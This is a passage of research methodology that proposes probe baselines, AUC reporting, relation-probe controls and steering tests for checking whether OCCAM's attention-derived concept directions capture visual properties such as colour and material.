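- the attention logits for each word, with the mixture's cut-off;
- the concept classifier that Wang and colleagues train on the resulting labels;
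- a linear probe trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or more correctly labelled objects from the training pictures;
- the same probe on ResNet34 features from before OCCAM's training, averaged inside the same boxes;
- a probe trained on random labels for the 96 kinds of object.

Comparing the first and third methods would isolate the effect of how the weights are obtained, because both scores are weighted sums of the same numbers. The number of labels the probe needs to perform as well as the attention method would measure how much labelling the attention method saves.

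Researchers should report both accuracy and AUC, because AUC does not depend on a cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits for "metal" have an AUC of 0.99, but the labels from the cut-off are 90% accurate while a supervised probe reaches 99%. The query would then rank objects well, but the mixture would have put the cut-off in the wrong place. If the AUC were 0.80 instead, the object vectors would contain the property but the single-word query would not isolate it. If the supervised probe also failed, the property might be missing from the vectors or present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

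If a probe detects "red" as accurately in the features from before OCCAM's training as in those from after it, training on questions did not have to create the visual distinction. OCCAM would still have learned which word goes with that distinction, which is part of what Wang and colleagues set out to recover.

Relation words need a probe for pairs of objects. A fair probe would use the same form as OCCAM's relation logit, including the products between the two objects' features. With 512 numbers per object, there are 262,144 such products, so the probe could easily memorise its training pairs. Researchers would need separate pictures for testing and a control task. They should also report results by the distance between the objects, since near-ties were a problem for the attention logits.

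To test whether a direction affects OCCAM's answers, researchers could move an object's vector by the same small amount along three directions: the one from the attention query, the one from the supervised probe and a random one. They would then ask OCCAM for the object's colour and check whether its shape, size and material stayed the same. A supervised probe might classify "red" more accurately while the attention direction had more influence on the answer, since OCCAM's read unit computes with it. De Senneville and colleagues found a similar difference for object names in Qwen3-VL-4B. With 16 labelled pictures per name, a trained probe recognised the names better than DaP (86.8% against 78.7%), but steering along the probe's directions succeeded less often than steering along DaP's (9.7% against 43.8%).
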